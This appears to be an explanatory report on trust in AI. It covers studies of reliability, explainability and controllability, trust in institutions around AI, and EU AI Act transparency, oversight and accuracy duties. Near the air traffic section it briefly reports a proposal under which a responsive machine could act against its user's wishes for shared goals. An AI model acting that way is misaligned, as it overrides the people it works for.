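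Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, ran that test with 97 employees of a large Swiss bank. Purpose (0.298) and propensity (0.340) were again significant, and process was again close to zero. Performance fell from the students' 0.377 to 0.224 and was no longer significant. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' value, so the drop doesn't show that performance matters less to bank employees than to students. The comparison is also limited because the employees did not use ChatGPT at work and the model fitted their answers imperfectly.

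The table compares the coefficients on trust, whether direct or indirect.

| Study | People | Perceived reliability or performance | Explainability or understanding | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Gong | 312 | 0.716 | 0.431, indirect | 0.066, indirect, not significant |
| Rehman | 342 | 0.492 | 0.388 | Not measured |
| Mejri and Skhiri | 238 | Not in the model of trust | 0.64 | 0.52, with social cues |
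| Karg and colleagues, students | 105 | 0.377 | 0.132, not significant | Not measured |
| Karg and colleagues, bank staff | 97 | 0.224, not significant | 0.011, not significant | Not measured |

Perceived reliability has a higher coefficient than understanding in all four studies that measured both. Only two of the five studies measured control, and their results were very different. The models differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

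### What a one-off survey can't establish about causes

Each of the five studies asked people about their beliefs and their trust in the same questionnaire. Rehman points out that trust could instead cause the beliefs, because people who trust a system may come to feel that they understand it. A nurse who has followed a triage tool for a year without trouble might well say she knows how it works.

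A third factor could also raise both answers. In both studies by Karg and colleagues, propensity to trust had a coefficient of about 0.55 on how well people thought ChatGPT performed. People who trust easily may therefore report both good performance and high trust, even if neither affects the other. Confidence in institutions could work the same way. None of the five studies measured it, but it had the highest coefficient on trust in AI (0.305) in *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, a 2026 survey of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates.

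The way people fill in questionnaires adds to the problem. Gong and Gong estimate that effects of the survey method, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, account for 24% to 37% of the variation in answers to their main items.

Overlapping items can create a correlation by themselves. One of the three trust items used by Gong and Gong is "I believe the agent is reliable when processing my tasks". Suppose trust were unrelated to perceived reliability, but one of the three trust items measured reliability. If that item correlated at 0.8 with the reliability scale, and the other two trust items at 0.7 with each other, the trust and reliability scores would still correlate at about 0.4. Overlap could therefore explain some of the coefficient of 0.716, but not all of it, because the other two trust items fit the scale at least as well as the overlapping one.

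Experiments avoid many of these problems. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output, chosen at random. The explanation had no reliable effect on how able, honest or well-meaning people thought the assistant was. A quarter of those who saw the explanation later said there had been none, so a more prominent one might have had more effect.

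The same experiment shows how far survey coefficients can exceed real effects. People who thought the assistant had many functions also thought it more intelligent, with a coefficient of 0.595. Displaying three functions raised the belief that it had many functions by 0.392. If the link between the two beliefs were entirely causal, perceived intelligence should have risen by about 0.23 (0.392 × 0.595). It rose by 0.128, roughly half as much, and even this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

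Reliability has the best evidence of causing trust, because Yin and colleagues changed the accuracy that participants saw and the participants' trust changed too. Experiments on explainability have conflicting results, and those on control show a clearer effect on use than on trust.

### Whether a total score makes sense

A hospital that compares two triage tools may want a single number for each. Suppose it scores them from 1 to 5.

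| | Reliability | Explainability | Controllability | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Second tool | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 |

The averages are equal, although nurses can hardly correct the first tool. With an average, four extra points on one dimension always make up for four missing points elsewhere. With a *weakest-link* rule, which takes the lowest score as the total, nothing can make up for a weakness. NIST favours something like this rule and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

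The weakest-link rule would have caught the problem with the first tool, but it gives too much weight to a single low score. It ranks a tool that scores 2 on everything above one that scores 5, 5 and 1, even if the 1 is for explainability and that tool has an excellent record with similar patients. Both rules also treat a 3 for controllability as equal to a 3 for reliability, though nobody has established a common unit.

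It seems better to set a minimum for each dimension according to the use, and to compare only the tools that meet all of them. A tool that sends patients home by itself needs a high minimum for controllability, while one that suggests which leaflet to hand out hardly needs any. The hospital should also keep the separate scores, because it cannot work out what to fix from an average of 3.67.

### When one strength can make up for another weakness

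Patients seem willing to trade one quality for another. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnoses a rash. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and an AI as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse than one, made them 19.1 points more likely. Although these effects on choice were similar, the better AI raised trust in the diagnosis more than the clinician did.

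These are averages over all the other features of a visit, so they don't show whether a clinician is worth more when the AI is poor, which the hospital would need to know. Mejri and Skhiri did not test such combinations either, and recommend experiments that vary the dimensions both separately and together. With two levels of each dimension, such an experiment would need eight versions of a triage tool.

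How much people value a quality also depends on the range they are offered. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gave 596 people in Singapore similar choices. Whether the doctor or the AI was responsible accounted for 31.5% of the importance of all features, explainability for 27.7%, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for only about 9%. But the worst AI on offer was as good as a doctor. In the American study, where some AIs were worse than a general practitioner, performance mattered more than anything else. Reaching a general practitioner's level added 19.1 points, the largest single step, while going from there to a specialist's level added only 5.7. People may therefore want a minimum of reliability first and care more about other qualities once they have it.

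Reliability can make up for a lack of explanation when people mainly want the right result. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a 2021 study of two British citizens' juries with 36 members, 86% of jurors preferred the most accurate and least explainable system for stroke care, and 92% did for kidney transplants. Most chose differently for recruitment and criminal justice, which is reasonable because a rejected applicant or a defendant may want to contest the decision.

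Control can sometimes make up for poor reliability. Suppose one triage tool is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, and nurses can't change its ratings. Another is wrong about 100, but nurses can override it and correct 60 of those errors. If they also wrongly override 1% of its 900 correct ratings, the total is 49 errors, one fewer than with the first tool. If they wrongly override 2%, the total is 58, and the hospital should prefer the first tool, provided all errors are equally serious.

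This kind of compensation works only if people can recognise the errors and have time to correct them before the errors cause harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and the combination of people and tool must still meet it. The less accurate tool is acceptable only because the nurses and the tool are reliable together.

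### How the dimensions depend on one another

A nurse who can override every rating but can't tell which are wrong has little useful control. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 systematic review, concludes that human oversight becomes superficial without adequate explainability. This is true if "explainability" includes knowing where a system fails. If the nurse knows that the tool's training data covered only adults, she knows to check its ratings of toddlers, even if she doesn't understand how it reaches each one.

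To help users catch an error, an explanation also has to cover the step where the error occurred. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of AI that judges from scans how far a cancer has spread, compared several types of explanation. One type let users check individual lesions but not the logic that turned them into a stage, so users could catch a misread lesion but might miss a mistake in the staging logic.

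The same explanation can help one person intervene and mislead another. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But with written explanations, people without experience of AI followed 73.3% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. If a hospital added such explanations to help nurses control a tool, nurses without experience of AI could become less likely to correct it.

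Explanations can also raise trust without any change in reliability. Gong and Gong found a strong link between perceived explainability and perceived reliability. If that link is at least partly causal, a good explanation makes a tool seem more reliable. That helps if nurses underrate the tool, but does harm if they already overrate it.

Using control too often can make results worse. If the nurses with the less accurate tool correct the same 60 errors but wrongly override 7% of its good ratings, 103 errors remain, three more than if they had left the tool alone. Frequent correction may also distort their view of the tool. Honeycutt and colleagues kept a face-detection system at 80% accuracy throughout. People who corrected its boxes by hand judged its change over time more negatively than those who only marked results as right or wrong. The researchers write in their abstract that correcting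 also lowered trust, but the difference in trust ratings in that experiment was not statistically significant.

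## Trust in the system around the AI

A nurse who uses a triage tool can watch it work, correct it and form an opinion of it. The patient may not know that software ranked him, but he still depends on the tool, as well as on the nurse, the hospital that bought it, the vendor that updates it and whoever investigates when it fails. Researchers who study socio-technical systems (the people and rules around a technology as well as the technology itself) therefore object that reliability, explainability and controllability are too narrow to capture the patient's trust, because they describe only the software.

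### People who never chose the AI

Most models of trust describe a person who judges a system, decides whether to take a risk on it, and acts. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that members of the public can seldom do any of this. They lack the expertise to judge an AI system, often don't know that they are dealing with one, and usually can't opt out. Even an expert could not keep assessing every system that affects her, because there are too many.

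One account holds that the public trusts or distrusts AI as an institution, meaning the rules that AI companies must follow and the bodies that enforce them, not the companies themselves. Similarly, people take medicines without reading the trial data because they assume that a regulator has read it. Such trust grows when people see the rules work, for example when a regulator publicly withdraws a harmful system.

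*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, traces the idea of trust in a system to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished trust in a person we know from trust in an institution such as law or money. Anthony Giddens added that the two can affect each other. A patient may trust a doctor he has never met because he trusts the hospital, or trust one doctor there despite distrusting the hospital.

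Knowles and Richards also conclude that explanations of how a model works have no direct role in public trust. Such explanations might even reduce it, by suggesting that people have to check the AI themselves. This is conjecture, since the paper has no data on it, and it applies better to the patient in the waiting room than to the loan applicant whom a bank has turned down. But Knowles and Richards do want auditors to have explanations and the public to be able to challenge AI.

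However, trust in institutions can't simply replace trust in the tool. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) holds that trust in AI depends at least partly on the organisation behind it but is not just a proxy for trust in its developers. *Conditional Values* (2026) treats trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts as separate attitudes. It cites work by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans sometimes increased trust in AI, as it might for someone who has had bad experiences with officials.

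### What a trust score leaves out

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what a designer could do with a trust score. A 5 out of 7 has no fixed meaning, and the gap between 4 and 5 may differ from the gap between 5 and 6. The same score for a self-driving car could concern the risk of arriving late or the risk of dying. If one type of explanation scores higher than another, a designer can't tell from the scores whether to adopt the higher-scoring type or accept any type that reaches some minimum. Most experiments also study one person supervising one AI system, which is unlike most workplaces.

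In one example, an orthopaedic clinic uses AI to look for small fractures in X-rays. Data scientists check the AI's performance, and clinicians use its findings to reach a diagnosis. The patient hears the diagnosis from a clinician who has consulted the AI, so the patient has to decide whether to trust the two as a pair.

Benk and colleagues propose two approaches. The first, which they call *constructivist*, still measures trust as a number, but for the whole clinic. Researchers list everyone involved, their roles and the rules they follow. They then measure trust in each interaction at several times and combine the results, for example as a weighted average.

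This would at least include the patient, but an average can hide low trust among patients, just as a tool's average score can hide a weakness. Benk and colleagues hope that designers will find and improve the interactions where trust is low. To do that, designers need the separate scores, and they would also have to find out whether the low trust is mistaken.

In the second approach, *trust enablement*, researchers would stop measuring trust and instead measure things that help people work with AI, such as how useful an explanation was or how well people resolve disagreements. For example, a patient might object that his wrist can't be broken because it isn't swollen. The clinician could explain that such a small fracture may not cause swelling, mark it on the X-ray and show him similar images. Researchers could then record how many exchanges and how much time the two needed to agree, and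 whether the patient's confidence in the clinician and the AI changed.

A clinic can act on such results more easily than on an average trust score. But a patient who gives up also agrees quickly, so researchers would have to check whether the diagnosis was right. Benk and colleagues present both approaches as proposals that still need testing.

### How air traffic controllers trust their tools

Fieldwork can show how trust works when many people share responsibility for a result. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers, for about an hour on average, and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents for air traffic control.

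Each controller is responsible for the aircraft in one sector of airspace and agrees with neighbouring controllers how aircraft will pass between sectors. Software warns them when aircraft may come too close to each other. The controllers rely on the software selectively. One said that at least half of the possible conflicts it displayed when an aircraft was due to climb were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another judged a tool "spot on" 90% of the time and watched it closely in situations where it had misled them before.

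Procter and Rouncefield use the term *trust contours* to describe how people trust the same tool more in some situations than in others. For example, an air traffic controller may accept a tool's warnings about aircraft in level flight but double-check its warnings about climbing aircraft. A single trust score would not show this difference.

Controllers learn a tool's strengths and limits partly from one another. They work in *watches*, groups that share a shift pattern, and they notice which shortcuts colleagues take and ask why. Watches differ in how they use the same tools. These differences may be harmless, since watches may handle different traffic, but a watch can also pass on a mistaken belief about a tool as easily as a correct one.

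*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes how controllers' trust in colleagues, in the institution and in technology is connected. It reports that controllers use more unspoken agreements and shortcuts with colleagues whose style they know. They are more formal with newly qualified colleagues and make their intentions explicit, but they start with some trust in them because they trust the training and testing that every controller has to pass. When controllers doubt a tool, they compare it with other tools, and they are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

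The 2025 paper concludes that AI tools can be useful in air traffic control without being perfectly dependable, if controllers know when to doubt them. This is good evidence against judging a tool in isolation, though the researchers assumed the overall process was safe and did not measure how much the controllers' habits contributed to that safety. Controllers also soon see whether two aircraft were on course to come too close, whereas the triage nurse may never learn what happened to her patient, so her sense of when to doubt the tool could stay wrong for years.

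AI agents could also reduce the experience that this kind of trust depends on. In one possible arrangement, an agent controls the sector and a person supervises the agent. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling aircraft to stay qualified, and the 2026 paper warns that people who only supervise may lose their skills.

Other researchers want the machine to do more of the adapting. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) criticises trust research for neglecting organisational and social factors, and recommends studying whether people and AI can influence each other's behaviour as well as whether the AI explains itself. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of Lee and See) propose measuring *responsivity*, a machine's ability to anticipate what a situation requires and respond usefully. One of their draft criteria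 is that the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, before those of the person working with it, so a highly responsive machine could still act against its user's wishes.

### Trust as a moral relationship

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that trust is a moral relationship between people, which AI only mediates. In this view, people who trust others accept that those others could harm them, and the people they trust owe them honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. It recommends that developers work with communities over the long term and follow four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means publishing the reasons for a design as well as its technical details.

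One example is AI that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would help decide what the system is for and what counts as success. If its advice harmed a patient, the people responsible would have to admit the failure, investigate it and try to repair the damage. Quietly fixing the error would make the software more reliable, but the vendor would still have wronged the patient.

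The argument explains why an apology can matter when a software update doesn't. It is less useful for choosing between two products, because the paper offers no way to measure whether such a relationship exists. Critics also find Ubuntu too vague to guide practice. In response, the paper proposes steps for each stage of development but doesn't test them.

Its claim about distrust is easier to apply: people with a history of being surveilled or excluded can reasonably distrust a system that complies with every rule. Interviews with professionals in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) likewise describe distrust as a rational response to repeated biased or unexplained outcomes. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI for health in Africa, several participants traced distrust to colonialism and to more recent exploitation. Such interviews help explain why people distrust AI, but they can't establish that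 the distrust is justified.

There is a good argument that distrust of an AI system is often reasonable even when the system has passed every required test. Suppose a city that once used traffic cameras to follow people home from a mosque now installs such a system. Good test results are evidence about the system, but they don't cancel what residents have learned from experience about how the city uses its systems. If the cameras also complied with the rules of their time, the residents have a further reason to doubt that compliance protects them.

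Distrust can be unreasonable, and even reasonable distrust can be mistaken. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) points out that anyone who distrusts one thing trusts something else, and proposes judging people's distrust by what they trust instead. Residents who rely on their own memory of the cameras have better grounds than those who rely on an anonymous rumour. One could also ask what would change their minds. If the city let residents inspect how it used the data and nothing they found could make a difference, their distrust would no longer be a response to evidence.

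### The three dimensions restated

A defender of the three dimensions can accept most of this and apply them to the whole arrangement instead of the software.

| Dimension | Question about the software | Question about the whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model perform as intended? | Do people and software together reach the right result, including by repairing mistakes? |
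| Explainability | Can someone give the reasons for an output? | Can the person affected get an account from someone who must answer for the decision? |
| Controllability | Can an operator correct or stop the system in time? | Can the person affected contest the decision, and can anyone withdraw the system? |

Air traffic control suggests that the first restatement is workable, since imperfect warnings can be part of a dependable process. The second restatement changes who does the explaining. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a *forum* that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A program can print its reasons but can't be answerable in this sense. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues accordingly hold that the people who design and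 deploy AI must answer for it.

The third restatement gives power to the person affected as well as the operator. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from *recourse*, finding out how to get a better one. A bank offers recourse when it tells a rejected applicant that she needs one fewer late payment. If the late payment was never hers, she needs to contest the refusal, and the bank may have an interest in hiding its mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore proposes a credible second look by a separate unit, with deadlines, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals and their outcomes.

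### A benefits office that does not answer

Suppose a state uses a model to decide applications for food benefits. The model gets 98% of decisions right every month and gives the same answer when a caseworker reruns a case. Every refusal letter includes the true reason, and any caseworker can correct the data and reverse a decision in a minute. The model is reliable, explainable and controllable.

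The model refuses a woman because her recorded income is $3,100 a month, above the $2,500 limit. Her employer reported a $1,200 pay cheque twice, so her real income is $1,900. She understands the letter and spots the mistake at once, but nobody answers any of her 14 calls to the appeals office.

The arrangement fails all three restated tests. She has a reason but can't reach anyone who must account for it, and the caseworker's power to correct the data doesn't help her. The joint process is also less reliable. Suppose the model decides 10,000 applications a month and its only errors are 200 wrongful refusals. If 150 of the people wrongly refused appeal successfully, 50 errors remain. If only 15 do, 185 remain, almost four times as many, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

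Something similar happened in Missouri without any AI model making the decisions. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses a court case about the state's call centre for food benefits. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by phone, and some called 10 or 20 times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. As many as half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. A judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to a fair procedure.

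Daw and colleagues call this *emergent arbitrariness* because it came from how demand, staffing and procedure interacted, not from any single rule. People who need food call again after hanging up, which adds to the congestion. If 32% of calls end in a hang-up and everyone keeps trying, 1,000 applicants make about 1,470 calls. A standard staffing formula assumes that callers who hang up won't call back, so it underestimates the staff needed. Shorter calls and less frequent benefit renewals would also reduce the load, and none of these remedies involves improving a model.

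A benefits office may have little incentive to fix its phones, because when people can't get through to appeal, their benefits stay unpaid. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that an effective appeal procedure makes a system bear some of the consequences of its errors. Institutions often resist this. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and found that the organisations involved denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed changes. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their disability support, the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. The claimants won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it when the study appeared. The 43 cases were all publicly visible, so they don't show how often ordinary appeals succeed.

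### What the restatement still leaves out

Being able to withdraw is little help to someone who needs the benefit. The woman with the wrong income record can't apply to a different state government the way a shopper can change shops. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* notes that people often keep using software they distrust because they would lose too much by leaving. Someone else, such as a court or a legislature, would have to be able to withdraw the system on her behalf.

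Appeals also miss errors when the people affected don't appeal. In the example, 50 of the 200 people the model wrongly refused did not appeal even when the office answered. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mashaw, who argues that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. An office has to check a sample of its decisions itself to learn its error rate.

A successful appeal may leave the rule unchanged. According to Pi and colleagues, Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants who challenged an algorithm that allocated home care, but resisted changing the algorithm for everyone. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* points out that a frontline official could once relax a rule for one person, but relaxing a rule built into software requires redesigning the system.

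The restated tests also leave out whether the rule is fair and whom it serves. *Humble Machines* (2022) cites Virginia Eubanks's account of automated welfare decisions in Indiana, where a single missing signature could count as a "failure to cooperate" and thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. An office could apply such a rule consistently, explain it in person and hear every appeal within a week, but each appeal would only confirm that the signature was missing. Like the insurer's symptom app, the office would do well on all three dimensions while working against the people who depend on it.

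The restatement also describes the arrangement as it is today, whereas people remember how it treated them. If the benefits office hires enough staff next month, it may pass all three tests, but a woman who went without food money for half a year still has good reason to keep a copy of every letter.

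## What the law requires on transparency, oversight and accuracy

The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and barely regulates most AI. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which are lawful but could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

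A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, including filtering job applications, assessing borrowers and triaging emergency patients, so the nurse's tool would count. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. If such a product needs an outside assessment before sale, AI that is a safety component of the product, or is the product itself, is high-risk.

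The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses the system in its work. For the triage tool, the vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the patient is neither.

| Duty | Closest dimension | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for deployers | Explainability | Most of the information is about reliability, and no output needs its own explanation |
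| Article 14: human oversight | Controllability | Overseers must also understand the system and know about automation bias |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reliability | It adds protection against attackers and sets no minimum accuracy |
| Article 86: explanation of decisions | Explainability | It covers the deployer's decision as well as the system's part in it |

### What the deployer must know

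The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Each system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people when appropriate. This would almost certainly apply to a triage tool trained only on adults.

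Most of this information is about reliability. One item is about explanations, and it requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. A vendor must describe such features if its tool has them, but this item doesn't require the vendor to build them.

A triage tool that displays only the word "urgent" could therefore probably comply, if the instructions explain what "urgent" means, how often the rating is right and when to doubt it. This reading is close to computational reliabilism, the view that a good track record can justify belief in an output that nobody can explain. A court could still read "interpret" more strictly, because it is hard to interpret a rating without some idea of what produced it.

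### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
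- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Overriding and stopping a system are forms of control. Understanding its limitations and interpreting its outputs belong with transparency and explainability, but they make sense here because control is of little use without them. For the triage tool, a safe state would presumably mean she still has a list of everyone waiting, including patients the tool has not yet rated.

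Awareness of automation bias fits none of the three dimensions because it concerns the overseer rather than the system. It is the closest the Act comes to requiring calibrated trust. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty falls mainly on providers, although both a system's design and the context of its use contribute to the bias. For example, a vendor can display a warning on the screen but has little control over a hospital that requires staff to justify every override in writing while patients are waiting.

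The duty is also hard to enforce. An authority could check whether the nurse received a warning, but it would struggle to prove what she was aware of when she accepted a particular rating. Awareness may not be enough either, since general instructions to be sceptical improved results in only one of the four experiments described earlier.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies what share of errors overseers must catch. The most specific rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities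 where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. It must also withstand attacks, such as tampering with the training data or designing an input to fool the model.

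The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. The level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the accuracy required of a triage tool could rise as better tools appear. The Act also leaves the choice of metric open, so a vendor could declare 80% accuracy both for a system that always fails the same two tasks in ten and for one that fails two in ten at random.

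The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" suggests that the consistency requirement is more about steady performance over the years than the same result on every run, so it may not separate these two systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

### The right to an explanation

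Under Article 86, a patient or job applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Articles 13 to 15 do not give them a right to an explanation. The Article 86 right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

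Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that a company can't avoid the duty to explain its decisions by having an employee approve each one. The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, largely does for fully automated decisions. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

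The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and it resisted, citing trade secrets.

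The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. The court requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable, so the bank could not send the loan applicant the false letter about her time with her employer. The letter that only listed her attributions would probably fail too.

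A company can't withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

The GDPR right to an explanation mainly covers fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. An employer whose recruiters almost always follow a hiring tool may therefore already owe applicants an explanation. If the recruiters weigh each case themselves, applicants would need to use Article 86 of the AI Act.

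### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their national authorities.

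| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 to 15 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both annexes, whose dates are eight months apart.

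The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August. It probably has little effect for now, because the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this test to a type and model, not to each copy sold. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model to private employers in 2029 without meeting Articles 13 to 15. The exemption, read literally, covers the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include a public hospital's triage tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

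The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support this knowledge. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

Some critics wanted the Omnibus to go further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus's changes mostly cosmetic and says they only postpone the problem. If she is right, the same dispute will return before December 2027.

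### The missing standards

The Act leaves many details to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that translate legal requirements into specifications. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but they have a strong incentive to do so. Once the EU's Official Journal refers to a standard, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that a system it doubts does not comply.

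The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They set the last quarter of 2026 as the new target in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

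By October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place, EN 18286, which covers *quality management*, meaning the procedures a provider uses to develop, document and maintain its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it mainly to Article 17, which requires such procedures. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with that article.

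The standards closest to reliability, explainability and controllability are not finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the drafts on transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development in July. In October, the Parliament's researchers wrote that every standard except EN 18286 was still under development. So a vendor can now get official recognition for its procedures, but there is no agreed test of whether the resulting tool is accurate enough or easy enough to override.

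The people who write the EU's AI standards will have a good deal of influence over what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws that apply to large *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mainly address catastrophic harm. A company that makes hiring software would normally fall outside them.

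California and New York require these developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Illinois goes further, requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in a state law (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

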